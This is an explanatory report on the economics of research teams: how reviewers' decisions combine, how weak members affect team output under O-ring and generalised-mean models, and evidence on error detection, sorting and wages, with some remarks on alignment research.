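When several people review the same work, the outcome also depends on how the organisation combines their decisions. Everyone makes mistakes, and Sah and Stiglitz argue in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) that organisations differ in how they combine these mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they compare two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it.

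Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of flawed ones, and reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Sound papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

In the hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a paper, so the chances of approval multiply as they do in an O-ring process. With ten reviewers who each approve about 80 percent of sound papers, only 11 percent of sound papers would get through. In the polyarchy, one approval is enough, so reviewers serve as backups for one another. This protects sound papers from a mistaken rejection but also gives flawed papers more chances to get in.

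The better rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If half the submitted papers are sound, requiring both approvals is better when the harm from a flawed paper exceeds about three quarters of the benefit from a sound one. A journal whose readers build directly on its results would probably want both approvals. A funder looking for one unusual idea among many cheap proposals might prefer to require only one.

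In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz add committees, where a set number of members must agree, and weigh the gains from more reviewing against its cost. The small committee in the last row of the table accepts more sound papers and fewer flawed ones than a single reviewer does, but it needs three people's time.

Time for checking may be hard to find. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on open-ended research. They estimate that they would need months to fully review a few weeks of the agents' output. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

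### How often research errors come to light

In the best-known test, peer reviewers caught only a minority of serious errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. They found an average of 2.58 to 3 of the nine major errors, or about 30 percent. If a check with that detection rate followed each of ten tasks, it would raise the chance of a sound result only from 0.35 to 0.47. Three independent reviewers would catch about two thirds of the errors if all errors were equally easy to find, but some are much harder to find than others.

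AI reviewers do better on similar tests. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports on a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers. Several AI systems together found 93 of them, though all the systems had trouble with omissions. It also cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, where the best setup found 71.6 percent of the errors. At that rate, a check after each of ten tasks would raise the chance of a sound result to 0.73, if the checks raised no false alarms. But AI reviewers do raise false alarms, and nobody knows whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

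Checkers who can run the code have more evidence to work with. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code. Some of the papers contained coding errors known to the organisers. One group of teams worked without AI, another could use ChatGPT freely, and a third had to leave the work to ChatGPT and was asked not to look at the paper or the code.

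| Teams | Reproduced the chosen results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People using AI | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI leading | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The teams that used AI freely reproduced almost as many results as the teams without it but found fewer than half as many major errors. Someone who measured only reproduction would have missed this difference. The teams with AI used ChatGPT models from 2024, so the results for AI are out of date. Everyone who took part became a co-author, so the participants had no reward for doing well.

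Getting the same numbers again is a weak test because rerunning the authors' code repeats their mistakes. The rerun and the original share a common cause of failure, as backups can. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 papers and could reproduce more than 85 percent of the claims from the same data. But an earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, excluding trivial problems such as missing software packages.

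Testing a claim with new evidence is a stricter check. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. For 151 of the claims (55 percent), the new test gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The other 45 percent did not necessarily contain a mistake, because a claim can also fail a new test if the original finding was due to chance or holds only in some circumstances.

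Published AI research also contains errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that examined 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas. Depending on the venue, between 24 and 36 percent of papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect the substance. The true figures could be higher, because the checker misses some mistakes, or lower, because some of those it flags may not be real.

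People may also look less hard for errors when they like a result. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six trials in which a type of school programme had raised test scores, then analysed data from an invented trial in two states. The data used 99 to mark a missing test score, as the documentation explained. Anyone who treated the 99s as real scores would conclude that the programme worked in one state and did harm in the other, when it had no effect in either. Applicants analysed the two states in random order.

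Of the applicants who had shown they could run a regression and who first saw the expected, positive result, only 7.8 percent noticed the problem at that point. An unexpected result raised detection by about 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 18 percent. This difference is only borderline significant, and the comparison Ferman and Finamor planned in advance was not significant by itself. The low detection rate is the firmer finding, although job applicants taking a test may be less careful than researchers checking their own papers.

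If the difference is real, the errors that survive checking are more likely to support what researchers already believe. Checkers with the same expectations would then tend to miss the same errors, so adding more of them would help less than adding independent checkers would.

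## What data on papers and patents show about research teams

Researchers can use databases of papers and patents to estimate how much a weak member reduces a research team's impact. *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents to test whether a team's impact, measured by citations from later work, depends more on its stronger or weaker members.

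In their model, each researcher has an index, a, which is the average impact of that person's work when he or she works alone. A team of n people has the expected impact

y = βₙ × ((a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ)

The part after βₙ is the generalised mean of the members' indices. If ρ is 1, all members count equally, and the lower ρ is, the more the weaker members count. The factor βₙ is the advantage of a team of n people over one person, so β₁ is 1.

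Databases list a paper's authors but not what each contributed. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimate individual contributions by following people from one team to another. Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, explains the idea with five workers. Two sometimes work alone, so their solo output shows directly how good they are. One of these two also works with a third person, whose quality can be inferred from their joint output. The fourth person's quality can be inferred from a team with two people already measured, and the fifth's from a joint project with the fourth. The method can't separate the contributions of two people who always work together.

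### How much the weaker author counts

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that ρ was below 1 in every field. The median was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, so a typical team's impact is close to the harmonic mean (ρ = −1) of its members' indices. The corresponding elasticities of substitution are about 0.40 for papers and 0.51 for patents. The median advantage of a two-person team, β₂, was 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents.

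If an author with an index of 20 writes a paper with someone whose index is 5, the harmonic mean of their indices is 8, and the paper's impact is 8 × 2.05, or 16.4. That is more than three times the impact of the weaker author's own papers, but less than the 20 that the stronger author averages alone. The table shows the results for other values of ρ.

| Rule | Mean of 20 and 5 | Impact of the joint paper |
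|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| ρ = −1.49 | 7.3 | 15.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 8.0 | 16.4 |
| Geometric mean | 10.0 | 20.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| Maximum | 20.0 | 41.0 |

These figures are only an illustration. They combine separate medians, and the field with the median ρ need not have the median β₂.

Under the harmonic mean, the stronger author's joint papers do better than his solo papers only if his partner's index is at least 6.5. For patents, where the advantage of working together is smaller, the partner's index must be at least 10.6. This fits Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that the advantage of teamwork declines as the gap between the members' indices grows. The formula also implies that a joint paper gains much more when the weaker author improves. It gains 2.5 if the weaker author's index rises from 5 to 6, but less than 0.2 if the stronger author's rises from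 20 to 21.

The estimates measure impact per paper and don't account for the time papers take. Two authors with an index of 20 can expect an impact of 41 from one joint paper and a total of 40 from two solo papers. They gain much from working together only if a joint paper takes each of them less time than a solo paper. The unequal pair can expect a total of 25 from two solo papers. If sharing the work lets them finish two joint papers in the same time, they can expect a total of 32.8, though the stronger author's average impact per paper falls.

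In all fields of science and patenting, researchers also worked with people of similar impact more often than they would by chance, as Kremer's model predicts.

### What an O-ring process would predict

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019) called these results an O-ring model of scientific research, but a strict O-ring process would produce a different value of ρ.

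An author who does all n tasks of a project alone, each with quality q, achieves qⁿ of its full value. If two authors do half the tasks each, they achieve

q₁^(n/2) × q₂^(n/2) = √(q₁ⁿ × q₂ⁿ)

This is the geometric mean of what the two would achieve alone, whatever the number of tasks. An evenly divided O-ring project therefore has a ρ of 0. With indices of 20 and 5 and the same team advantage, the project would have an impact of 20.5, slightly more than the stronger author achieves alone. The measured medians of ρ are well below 0, so the weaker author lowers the result by more than the O-ring formula predicts.

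An uneven division of labour could explain the difference by making a strict O-ring process look like a harmonic mean. If the weaker author does a share w of the tasks, the geometric mean becomes 20^(1−w) × 5^w. This equals 8, the harmonic mean, when w is about two thirds. Junior researchers often do most of the work on a paper they write with a senior colleague, so a share of this size is plausible.

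One weak member does not necessarily ruin a team's result when ρ is below 1. At a ρ of 0.5, for example, an author with an index of 20 and a partner with an index of 0 would still have a mean of 5. Their harmonic mean would be 0. Smaller shortfalls lower the harmonic mean less, especially when they affect the stronger member. For a pair with indexes of 20 and 5, halving the 20 lowers it by 17 percent, while halving the 5 lowers it by 44 percent.

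### Citations and the choice of partners

The estimates bear only indirectly on whether a weak partner makes a paper wrong, because citations measure influence, and a faulty paper can be influential. A low index also doesn't show that an author makes many mistakes, since someone who works on unpopular questions will have a low index too. Readers may also cite a paper because they recognise a famous name on it, but that should make the stronger author count for more, so it is unlikely to explain why the weaker author counts for more.

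A more serious problem is that researchers choose their partners and projects. A professor might keep her best ideas for papers with eminent colleagues and give minor questions to her students. The papers with students would then get fewer citations even if the students did everything perfectly, and the formula would wrongly attribute the difference to the students, making ρ look lower than it is.

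Bonhomme acknowledges that his method has the same weakness, because it assumes that people who join a team know nothing in advance about the project's prospects beyond the quality of its members. Employers also restrict the choice of partners. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang point out that existing models of how inventors form teams leave out firm boundaries.

The results also depend on how success is measured. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, examined more than 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020 and recorded what share of each article's authors had never published before. Articles with a larger share of beginners had fewer citations, as one would expect if inexperience lowers a team's quality. But they scored higher on disruption, which is high when later papers cite an article without also citing the earlier work it drew on. The link between beginners and disruption held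 in all 146 disciplines with enough data. The overall correlation is only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in disruption, and the relationship may not be causal.

For patents, *Two sides of the same coin* similarly associates star inventors with higher technological impact but lower novelty. A team member who seems weak on one measure may therefore be useful on another. In alignment research, new ideas and reliable tests are both valuable, so it would matter which a funder wanted.

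Another way to measure individuals is to divide the credit for joint work. In *Teamwork and Individual Productivity*, Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich (2020) give each researcher a score equal to the sum of their credit from all projects, and divide each project's credit in proportion to the members' scores. Suppose the authors in the earlier example have one solo paper each, worth 20 and 5, and one joint paper worth 16.4. The stronger author gets 13.1 of the credit for the joint paper and the weaker one gets 3.3. The score is built on the assumption that stronger members deserve more credit, so this result doesn't contradict Ahmadpoor and Jones, and the score can't show which member limits a team's output.

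### Pairs of economists and inventors

Bonhomme estimated the average output of different kinds of pairs without assuming that output follows a generalised mean. He used articles by economists from 1995 to 1999, rated by journal quality, and US patents in computers and communications from the same years, rated by citations. For this analysis he kept people with at least five articles or patents who worked alone or in pairs, which left 4,825 economists and 1,871 inventors. He used a statistical model to sort each group into four types. The table shows the average output of the top type with different partners, with different units in each column.

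| Partner of a top researcher | Economists | Inventors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.94 | 65.08 |
| Lowest type | 11.27 | 13.97 |
| Second-lowest type | 4.07 | 29.70 |
| Second-highest type | 10.12 | 53.32 |
| Another top researcher | 23.34 | 112.99 |

In both groups, top researchers did better work with another top researcher than alone, and worse work with anyone else. This supports Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that large differences between partners remove the advantage of working together.

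The estimates also suggest that strong researchers are complements. A pair of top economists produces 23.34 and a pair of the second-highest type produces 3.81, for a total of 27.15. If the same four people form two mixed pairs, they produce 2 × 10.12 = 20.24. For inventors, the totals are 140.29 and 106.64. Among economists of the two lowest types, however, mixed pairs produce more, 1.68 in total compared with 1.18. Bonhomme calculated that maximising total output requires top researchers to work together, but does not require this of the lowest types.

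No single formula fits all these pairs well. Economists of the two highest types both gain about 50 percent from a partner of their own type. If a mixed pair of these types gained as much, its output would be 6.7 using the harmonic mean of their solo output, 9.4 using the geometric mean and 13.3 using the arithmetic mean. The estimate of 10.12 is closest to the geometric mean, which is what an evenly divided O-ring project would produce. But top economists did much better with the lowest type than with the second-lowest, which no generalised mean would predict. The estimate for top economists paired with the lowest type may be unreliable. Such pairs hardly ever occur in another version of the model, which also includes how teams form.

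The effect of combining particular people is small compared with everything else that affects a paper or patent. Bonhomme split the variation in output among two-person teams of economists and of inventors into its sources. Differences between individuals accounted for about 30 percent in both groups, while interactions between partners accounted for only 1.5 to 2.5 percent among economists and 5 to 8 percent among inventors. More than half came from factors that the researchers' types did not explain. As the table shows, a small share of the total variation can still mean a large loss for a particular team.

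The evidence of complementarity among inventors also depends on how the model treats their choice of partners. When Bonhomme estimated output and team formation together, interactions accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. But the main model's predictions held up in later data. Pairs of inventors it had classed as top based on their 1995 to 1999 patents also had the most citations for joint patents granted from 2000 to 2005, although the differences between types were smaller.

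Bonhomme also found a much smaller advantage from teamwork than Ahmadpoor and Jones did. In a simpler model that adds the members' contributions, two economists of the same quality produced work rated 34 percent higher than either would alone. The gain for inventors was 8 percent. The studies used different samples, measures and formulas, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Since β₂ determines whether a strong researcher gains from a weaker partner, the break-even indices of 6.5 and 10.6 are also uncertain.

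### What happens when a colleague dies

A sudden death removes a team member for reasons unrelated to the project's quality, which avoids much of the bias that arises because people choose their partners. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 star scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. A 2007 draft by Azoulay and colleagues used 137 stars and reported a fall of 8 to 18 percent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the sample and method.

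In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to study ordinary inventors. Eight years after an inventor's early death, co-inventors earned 4 percent less and produced 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have. The losses came mainly from close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that a partnership becomes more valuable as people gain experience working together, and that the survivors lose this value when one of them dies.

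Losses of 5 to 15 percent don't rule out a strict O-ring model, in which a project with a missing task produces nothing. The studies measure a survivor's whole output, including work that never involved the person who died. Suppose a quarter of a scientist's output came from joint projects with a star who then died. If all those projects stop and nothing replaces them, the scientist's output falls by 25 percent. If someone else takes over the star's tasks and the projects keep 80 percent of their value, it falls by 5 percent.

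A 5 percent fall is therefore equally compatible with an O-ring process in which people are replaceable and with a process in which contributions add up and the star used to contribute 5 percent. Telling these apart would require data on what happened to each unfinished project and who took over each task.

MIT News reported that, in an earlier version of the star study, the deaths did not affect current collaborations and losses appeared only several years later. If each star had been doing a task nobody else could do, current projects should have suffered first. The delay suggests that survivors could finish existing work but later had fewer good ideas or opportunities. In line with this, the published study found that losses depended more on shared research topics than on shared locations or social ties.

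Fields also adapt when they lose a star scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* examines the fields in which 452 eminent scientists were active when they died. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in these fields and people who had not worked with them published more. The presence of a star seems to have discouraged outsiders from entering. A study that followed only the collaborators would therefore overstate the loss to the field.

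These studies suggest that research teams have few members whose loss would permanently stop current work. They provide less evidence about the effect of a member who stays and does poor work. After a death, colleagues know that a task needs a new person, but they have no reason to step in when an error goes undetected. The O-ring formula could therefore fit the effects of undetected errors well even if it fits the effects of losing a member badly.

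### What a retraction does to other papers

Retracting one paper can reduce citations to its authors' earlier work. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones (2013) found that after a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year compared with closely matched papers by other people. There was no such loss when the retracted paper's authors had reported the error themselves.

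Azoulay, Furman, Krieger and Murray (2015), in *Retractions*, studied citations to papers on topics closely related to those of more than 1,100 retracted papers. After the retractions, citations to the related papers fell by 5 to 10 percent and stayed lower. The fall was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake.

Such losses can arise even if the papers do not depend on one another. Suppose half of all authors are careful and 5 percent of their papers are faulty, while the other half are careless and 30 percent of theirs are faulty. A reader who knows nothing about an author should expect 17.5 percent of the author's papers to be faulty. If one turns out to be faulty, the author is probably careless, and the reader should expect about 26 percent of the others to be faulty. The expected share of sound papers falls from 82.5 to about 74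 percent, a relative fall of roughly 11 percent.

Papers by one author can therefore share a cause of failure without each relying on the one before. This may also explain why self-reported errors do no harm, since an author who admits a mistake gives readers evidence of carefulness as well as of error.

Citation losses after a retraction measure trust, and they may be larger or smaller than the damage to the research itself. A later paper that used a retracted dataset could be worthless and still keep most of its citations, while a sound paper on the same topic could lose some because readers now doubt the whole line of work. The modest average losses are evidence that researchers do not treat a field's papers as one O-ring product, in which a single failure destroys the rest. They do not show how many individual papers depend on a faulty result.

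### One researcher as a product of abilities

Shockley models a researcher's output as the product of eight abilities, so someone 50 percent above average at all of them produces 25.6 times the average output. If that person is only half as good as the average at one ability, such as finishing a paper after a reviewer has criticised it, the output falls to 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or 8.5 times the average. The researcher is still exceptional, but that one weakness has removed two thirds of the possible output.

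If a researcher's output is the product of eight independent abilities, each equally likely to be 1.5 (a strength) or 0.5 (a weakness), a few researchers produce much of the total. Average output is 1, but a researcher with four strengths and four weaknesses produces only 1.5⁴ × 0.5⁴, or 0.32. Only 9 of every 256 researchers (3.5 percent) have at least seven strengths, and they produce 37 percent of all output.

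These figures describe people who do everything alone. A partner can take over the tasks a researcher does badly. If two researchers each have four strengths, and each is strong exactly where the other is weak, each produces 0.32 alone. If each does only the tasks he or she does well, their joint project has the full value of 25.6, or 80 times as much. Two people with the same four strengths would gain nothing from dividing the tasks, and their joint project would still be worth 0.32.

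Ahmadpoor and Jones's formula would predict the same result for both pairs, because all four people have the same index. Their estimate of ρ is an average over teams of both kinds. A research group's tasks could multiply exactly as Kremer describes, and the group could still make good use of people with poor individual records, as long as it knows who is bad at what.

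## Why strong researchers would be grouped together

When a project's value is the product of how well each task is done, total output also depends on who works with whom. Suppose two researchers have a quality of 0.9 and two have a quality of 0.6. They form two pairs, and each pair has a project with two tasks, one for each member. If the two strong researchers work together, the projects are worth 0.81 and 0.36 of full value, a total of 1.17. If each strong researcher works with a weak one, both projects are worth 0.54, a total of 1.08.

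Economists call the grouping of people of similar skill positive assortative matching, or sorting. With two people of quality a and two of quality b, sorted pairs produce a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² more than mixed pairs. This gain is never negative, but it is small when people are similar. It is 0.09 in this example and would be 0.01 if the qualities were 0.9 and 0.8.

The gain from sorting is much larger when projects have more tasks. If ten researchers of each quality form two teams of ten, sorted teams produce 0.355 in total, compared with 0.092 for evenly mixed teams.

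### What decides the best pairing

A pair's output is q₁ × q₂, so a small improvement in one member raises output by that improvement times the other member's quality. The same improvement is therefore worth more with a better partner. The derivative of output with respect to q₁ is q₂, and the derivative of that with respect to q₂ is 1. Sorting follows because this cross derivative is positive. For n tasks with capital, Kremer's cross derivative is n B k^α, which is also positive.

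Competition can produce sorting even if nobody plans it. A firm that employs a researcher of quality 0.9 gains 0.27 by replacing a partner of 0.6 with one of 0.9. A firm that employs a researcher of quality 0.6 gains only 0.18 from the same replacement, so the first firm can outbid the second for the stronger partner.

Kremer's argument works for any formula that treats all tasks alike and has a positive cross derivative. His milder variant, in which differences in skill have small effects on output, therefore also leads to sorting. Other formulas lead to different pairings, as the table shows for the same four researchers.

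| How a pair's members combine | Total, similar pairs | Total, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Minimum | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Either can do the one task (backup) | 1.83 | 1.92 |
| Maximum | 1.50 | 1.80 |

If a team's output is the sum of its members' contributions, how researchers are paired doesn't affect total output. If one member is the other's backup, a strong backup adds more when the partner is weak, so the cross derivative of output with respect to the two members' skill is negative.

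A positive cross derivative can also arise even when mistakes do little damage. Kremer suggests that doctors, lawyers and academics may work with people of similar skill because good workers are better at teaching colleagues and learning from them.

### Wages that rise faster than skill

Sorting also determines wages in Kremer's model. Leave out capital and suppose that competition forces firms to pay out everything they produce. A firm whose workers both have quality q gains q for each unit of improvement in one of them. The wage must rise at exactly that rate, or the firm would prefer a better or a worse worker. Adding up these increases from a quality of zero gives

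w(q) = q²/2

so a worker of quality 0.9 earns 0.405 and a worker of quality 0.6 earns 0.18. The better worker is 1.5 times as good and earns 2.25 times as much. A firm that hired one of each would pay 0.585 for an output of 0.54 and lose money. For n tasks with capital, the wage is

w(q) = (1 − α) qⁿ B k^α

which is an equal share of the part of output that goes to labour.

These wages explain why a firm might reject a competent applicant instead of offering lower pay. A firm that already pays 0.405 to a worker of quality 0.9 could offer an applicant of quality 0.6 at most 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.405 = 0.135, less than the 0.18 the applicant can earn elsewhere. An applicant of quality below 0.45 would have to pay the firm for the job. Kremer's example is a construction company that interviews many bricklayers to find one whose skill matches that of its carpenters, electricians and plumbers.

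The model also predicts that firms that pay more in one occupation pay more in others. Secretaries at investment banks do earn more than secretaries at local branches of retail banks. Kremer acknowledges that firms may instead pay them more out of fairness, or because the whole industry is unusually profitable.

### Why the best workers do the last stages

Sobel showed that when a team works in sequence and notices each failure immediately, its most accurate workers should do the final steps. Kremer reaches the same conclusion for an economy in which firms compete for workers.

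If 100 workers of quality 0.9 and 100 of quality 0.6 make a two-stage product from free raw material, the best plan puts all the weaker workers and about 21 of the stronger ones on the first stage. The other 79 stronger workers do the second stage, and together the workers finish 71 products. If all the stronger workers do the first stage instead, and nearly all the weaker workers do the second, they finish only 56.

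Kremer proves the general result with prices. A worker at stage i uses an input with price pᵢ₋₁ and, with probability q, turns it into something with price pᵢ. Since firms make no profit, the wage is

w = q pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

An extra unit of quality is therefore worth pᵢ, and this price rises from stage to stage. In the example, a half-finished product is worth 0.47 of a finished one. Raising a worker's quality by 0.1 adds 0.1 to output at the second stage but only 0.047 at the first. If a better worker is at an earlier stage than a worse one, the two can earn more in total by swapping places.

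Kremer uses this to explain why poor countries concentrate on farming and other early stages of production. El Salvador had a twelfth as much arable land per person as Canada, but agriculture made up 19 percent of its output, compared with 3 percent in Canada. He accepts that other explanations are possible.

In research, the argument for assigning the best people to the final stages applies only to mistakes that someone notices in time. A team that can recognise a faulty dataset should give its most reliable member the expensive final experiment. But a badly chosen question may go unnoticed until the results are in. In that case, the mistake wastes all the work that follows, and there is no reason to save the strongest researcher for the end.

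### When only a test shows skill

Sorting cannot be perfect in a small population, even if everyone's quality is known, and people have to work with whoever comes closest to their own. Kremer points out that Fred Astaire came from Omaha and Ginger Rogers from Independence, Missouri, and they had to go to New York to meet. A large city offers closer matches, so skilled people gain more from moving there.

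Kremer considers imperfect information a more important obstacle. In this part of his model, even the workers themselves see their skill only through a test score t, which equals true quality multiplied by a random error. Let θ be the share of the variation in (the logarithm of) test scores that comes from real differences in skill. Firms group people with the same score, and the wage is proportional to

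t^(nθ) × q̄^(n(1 − θ))

where q̄ is the typical quality of all workers. When the test is noisy, firms give less weight to the score and more to what they know about workers in general.

With ten tasks and a θ of one half, a worker who becomes one percent better can expect about 5 percent higher pay. If everyone becomes one percent better, output per worker rises by about 10 percent. Workers therefore receive only part of the benefit of their own training and invest too little in it. Kremer concludes that an education subsidy would help. The subsidy would also have a multiplier effect, because each person gains more from training when their likely colleagues are better trained.

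This effect can be strong enough to create several equilibria, outcomes that persist because nobody gains by being the only one to change. In one example, projects have ten tasks and each person's quality is either 0.9 or 0.6. Training raises a person's chance of reaching 0.9 from 40 to 80 percent. A test passes 80 percent of the stronger people and 20 percent of the weaker ones. Firms group people with the same test result into teams and pay them their expected output, measured as a share of what a member of a faultless team would earn.

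| | Everyone trains | Nobody trains |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after passing the test | 0.286 | 0.134 |
| Pay after failing the test | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| Expected gain from one person's training | 0.055 | 0.029 |

Training raises the chance of passing by 24 percentage points, which gives the gains in the last row. If training costs 0.04, it is worthwhile when everyone else trains but not when nobody else does. Either situation can therefore last, although average pay after the cost of training is 0.17 when everyone trains and 0.07 when nobody does.

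In Kremer's model, several equilibria are more likely when the test is noisy, but they also require increasing returns to skill and cannot occur in his milder variant. Underinvestment does not require increasing returns, so it is the more general result.

### Unequal tasks

Kremer's formula gives every task the same weight. Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, change this by giving each firm a manager and an assistant, with output

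y = q(assistant) × q(manager)²

Output is more sensitive to the manager's skill, so the better of two workers should manage. If the earlier workers of quality 0.9 and 0.6 form mixed pairs, each pair produces 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486, for a total of 0.972, while similar pairs produce a total of 0.9³ + 0.6³ = 0.945. The tasks are still complements, but mixed pairs now do better because similar pairs put a weak worker in charge of one firm and make a strong worker an assistant in the other.

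Large differences in skill reverse the result. Let L be the lower quality and H the higher. Mixed pairs produce more when L³ + H³ is less than 2LH², which is true when L is more than 0.618 times H. If the weaker workers have a quality of 0.5 instead of 0.6, similar pairs produce 0.854 and mixed pairs 0.810.

Kremer and Maskin use the model to explain why people with similar pay increasingly worked together. In France, the correlation between the log wages of workers in the same business unit rose from 0.36 in 1986 to 0.44 in 1992. Wider differences in skill could cause such a rise without any change in the production function, so stronger sorting doesn't prove that tasks have become more complementary.

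Research projects often have a lead, who chooses the question and method, and junior members, who carry out the plan. If the project's success depends more on the lead's skill than on the junior members', pairing a good researcher with somewhat weaker junior members may be better than putting two equally good researchers on one project. Someone of middling skill may then have to choose between a junior position in a strong group and a senior one in a weaker group. Kremer and Maskin describe the same choice for business graduates.

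### Jobs that tolerate mistakes

Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* models an economy with some jobs where the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, and some where it doesn't. The Foolproof sector contains the second kind, such as house cleaning, where quantity can replace quality.

A worker who is 90 percent as good as the best workers would earn 81 percent of their wage in an O-ring job with two tasks, and 35 percent in one with ten. The same worker earns 90 percent of their wage in a Foolproof job, so weaker workers choose Foolproof jobs. Some strong workers join them, until strong workers earn the same in both sectors.

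Pay in this economy is proportional to skill, even though small shortfalls in skill greatly reduce output in O-ring jobs. If there are too many weaker workers for the Foolproof sector, strong workers all take O-ring jobs and the pay gap widens. With still more weaker workers, some of them form their own O-ring firms, which produce much less.

An O-ring process could therefore operate in part of the field even if pay differences among alignment researchers were small and some strong researchers held jobs that tolerate mistakes, such as trying out many ideas that take few resources to test. A test of the model would have to examine how a researcher's output depends on their colleagues within each kind of work.

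### Evidence from firms

In *Superstar Teams*, Freund (2024) derives sorting from specialised skills instead of damaging mistakes. Team members divide the tasks so that each does what they are relatively good at. A talented worker with a weak colleague has to take on more tasks, including some she does slowly, and loses more output this way than a less talented worker would. Teams do best when their members have similar overall talent but different strengths.

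Freund tested this on German employment records from 2010 to 2017, with 3.6 million yearly observations. He ranked workers by the pay they tended to receive across jobs and years, and examined how their wages changed with their colleagues' average rank. When that average rose by one tenth of the scale, wages rose more for workers in the top tenth than for workers in the fifth tenth. The difference was about 3 percent of the average wage. The pattern was stronger in industries with complex tasks, such as architecture and chemicals, than in hotels or furniture making.

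This supports complementarity between colleagues, but not Kremer's formula in particular, because Freund's model has no increasing returns to team quality. Freund also had to infer output from wages and treat each workplace as one team.

Within one company, however, better workers tended to be on production lines with worse managers. *No Line Left Behind* (Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues, 2023) used more than three years of daily records from six garment factories in Bengaluru, India, where each line had about 60 workers and a line manager. The correlation between worker and manager quality was −0.16. Yet the paper estimated that matching the best workers with the best managers would raise productivity by 1 to 4 percent.

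The company apparently gave up this output to meet deadlines. Half of its production managers, who each oversee several lines, said that missing a single deadline could cause significant losses, and a third said that one late order could end the relationship with a buyer. Over 90 percent said they would move workers between lines to help a slow one catch up. The mixing was strongest in the factories where managers worried most about delays, and it increased in the days after a large buyer placed an order.

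Mixed teams do not prove that contributions simply add up. In the first example, pairing the two strongest researchers gives the highest total but leaves the other project at 0.36. A funder who needs at least 0.5 from both projects has to accept mixed pairs and a lower total.

Sorting may also differ between levels of an organisation. In *Firm Structure and Occupational Sorting*, a preliminary paper on German workers who change jobs, Lopes and Toledo (2026) find that people who move to higher-paying firms tend to have more subordinates but a lower relative rank. They interpret this as pairing of unlike with unlike across layers of the hierarchy, and of like with like across ranks.

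### Where a strong alignment researcher adds most

The best place for a strong alignment researcher depends on how the tasks in a group's project combine. Suppose two groups each have a project with three tasks. The strong group does two at a quality of 0.9, and the weak group does two at 0.6. Both do the third at 0.5, which a new researcher would raise to 0.9 in whichever group they joined.

| How the three tasks combine | Gain in the strong group | Gain in the weak group |
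|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.405 to 0.729, or 0.324 | 0.180 to 0.324, or 0.144 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0.3 |

The product might describe a single experiment that needs sound data, code and analysis. The sum fits three separate findings, and the maximum fits three attempts at the same problem when the group can recognise and use the best one. Even under the product, the weak group should get the researcher if its project is more than 2.25 times as important as the strong group's. The researcher raises output by the same proportion in both groups, so a difference in the importance of the projects can easily outweigh the difference in quality.

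The rule can also change between the project and the field. Suppose the qualities in the first example are independent chances of success. If the field needs at least one of the two projects to succeed, similar pairs have a 0.88 chance and mixed pairs 0.79. If it needs both to succeed, the chance is 0.29 either way, because the same four qualities are multiplied together. So there can be more reason to group the strongest researchers when the field needs only one good result, even though spreading them out is better when the maximum rule applies within each group.

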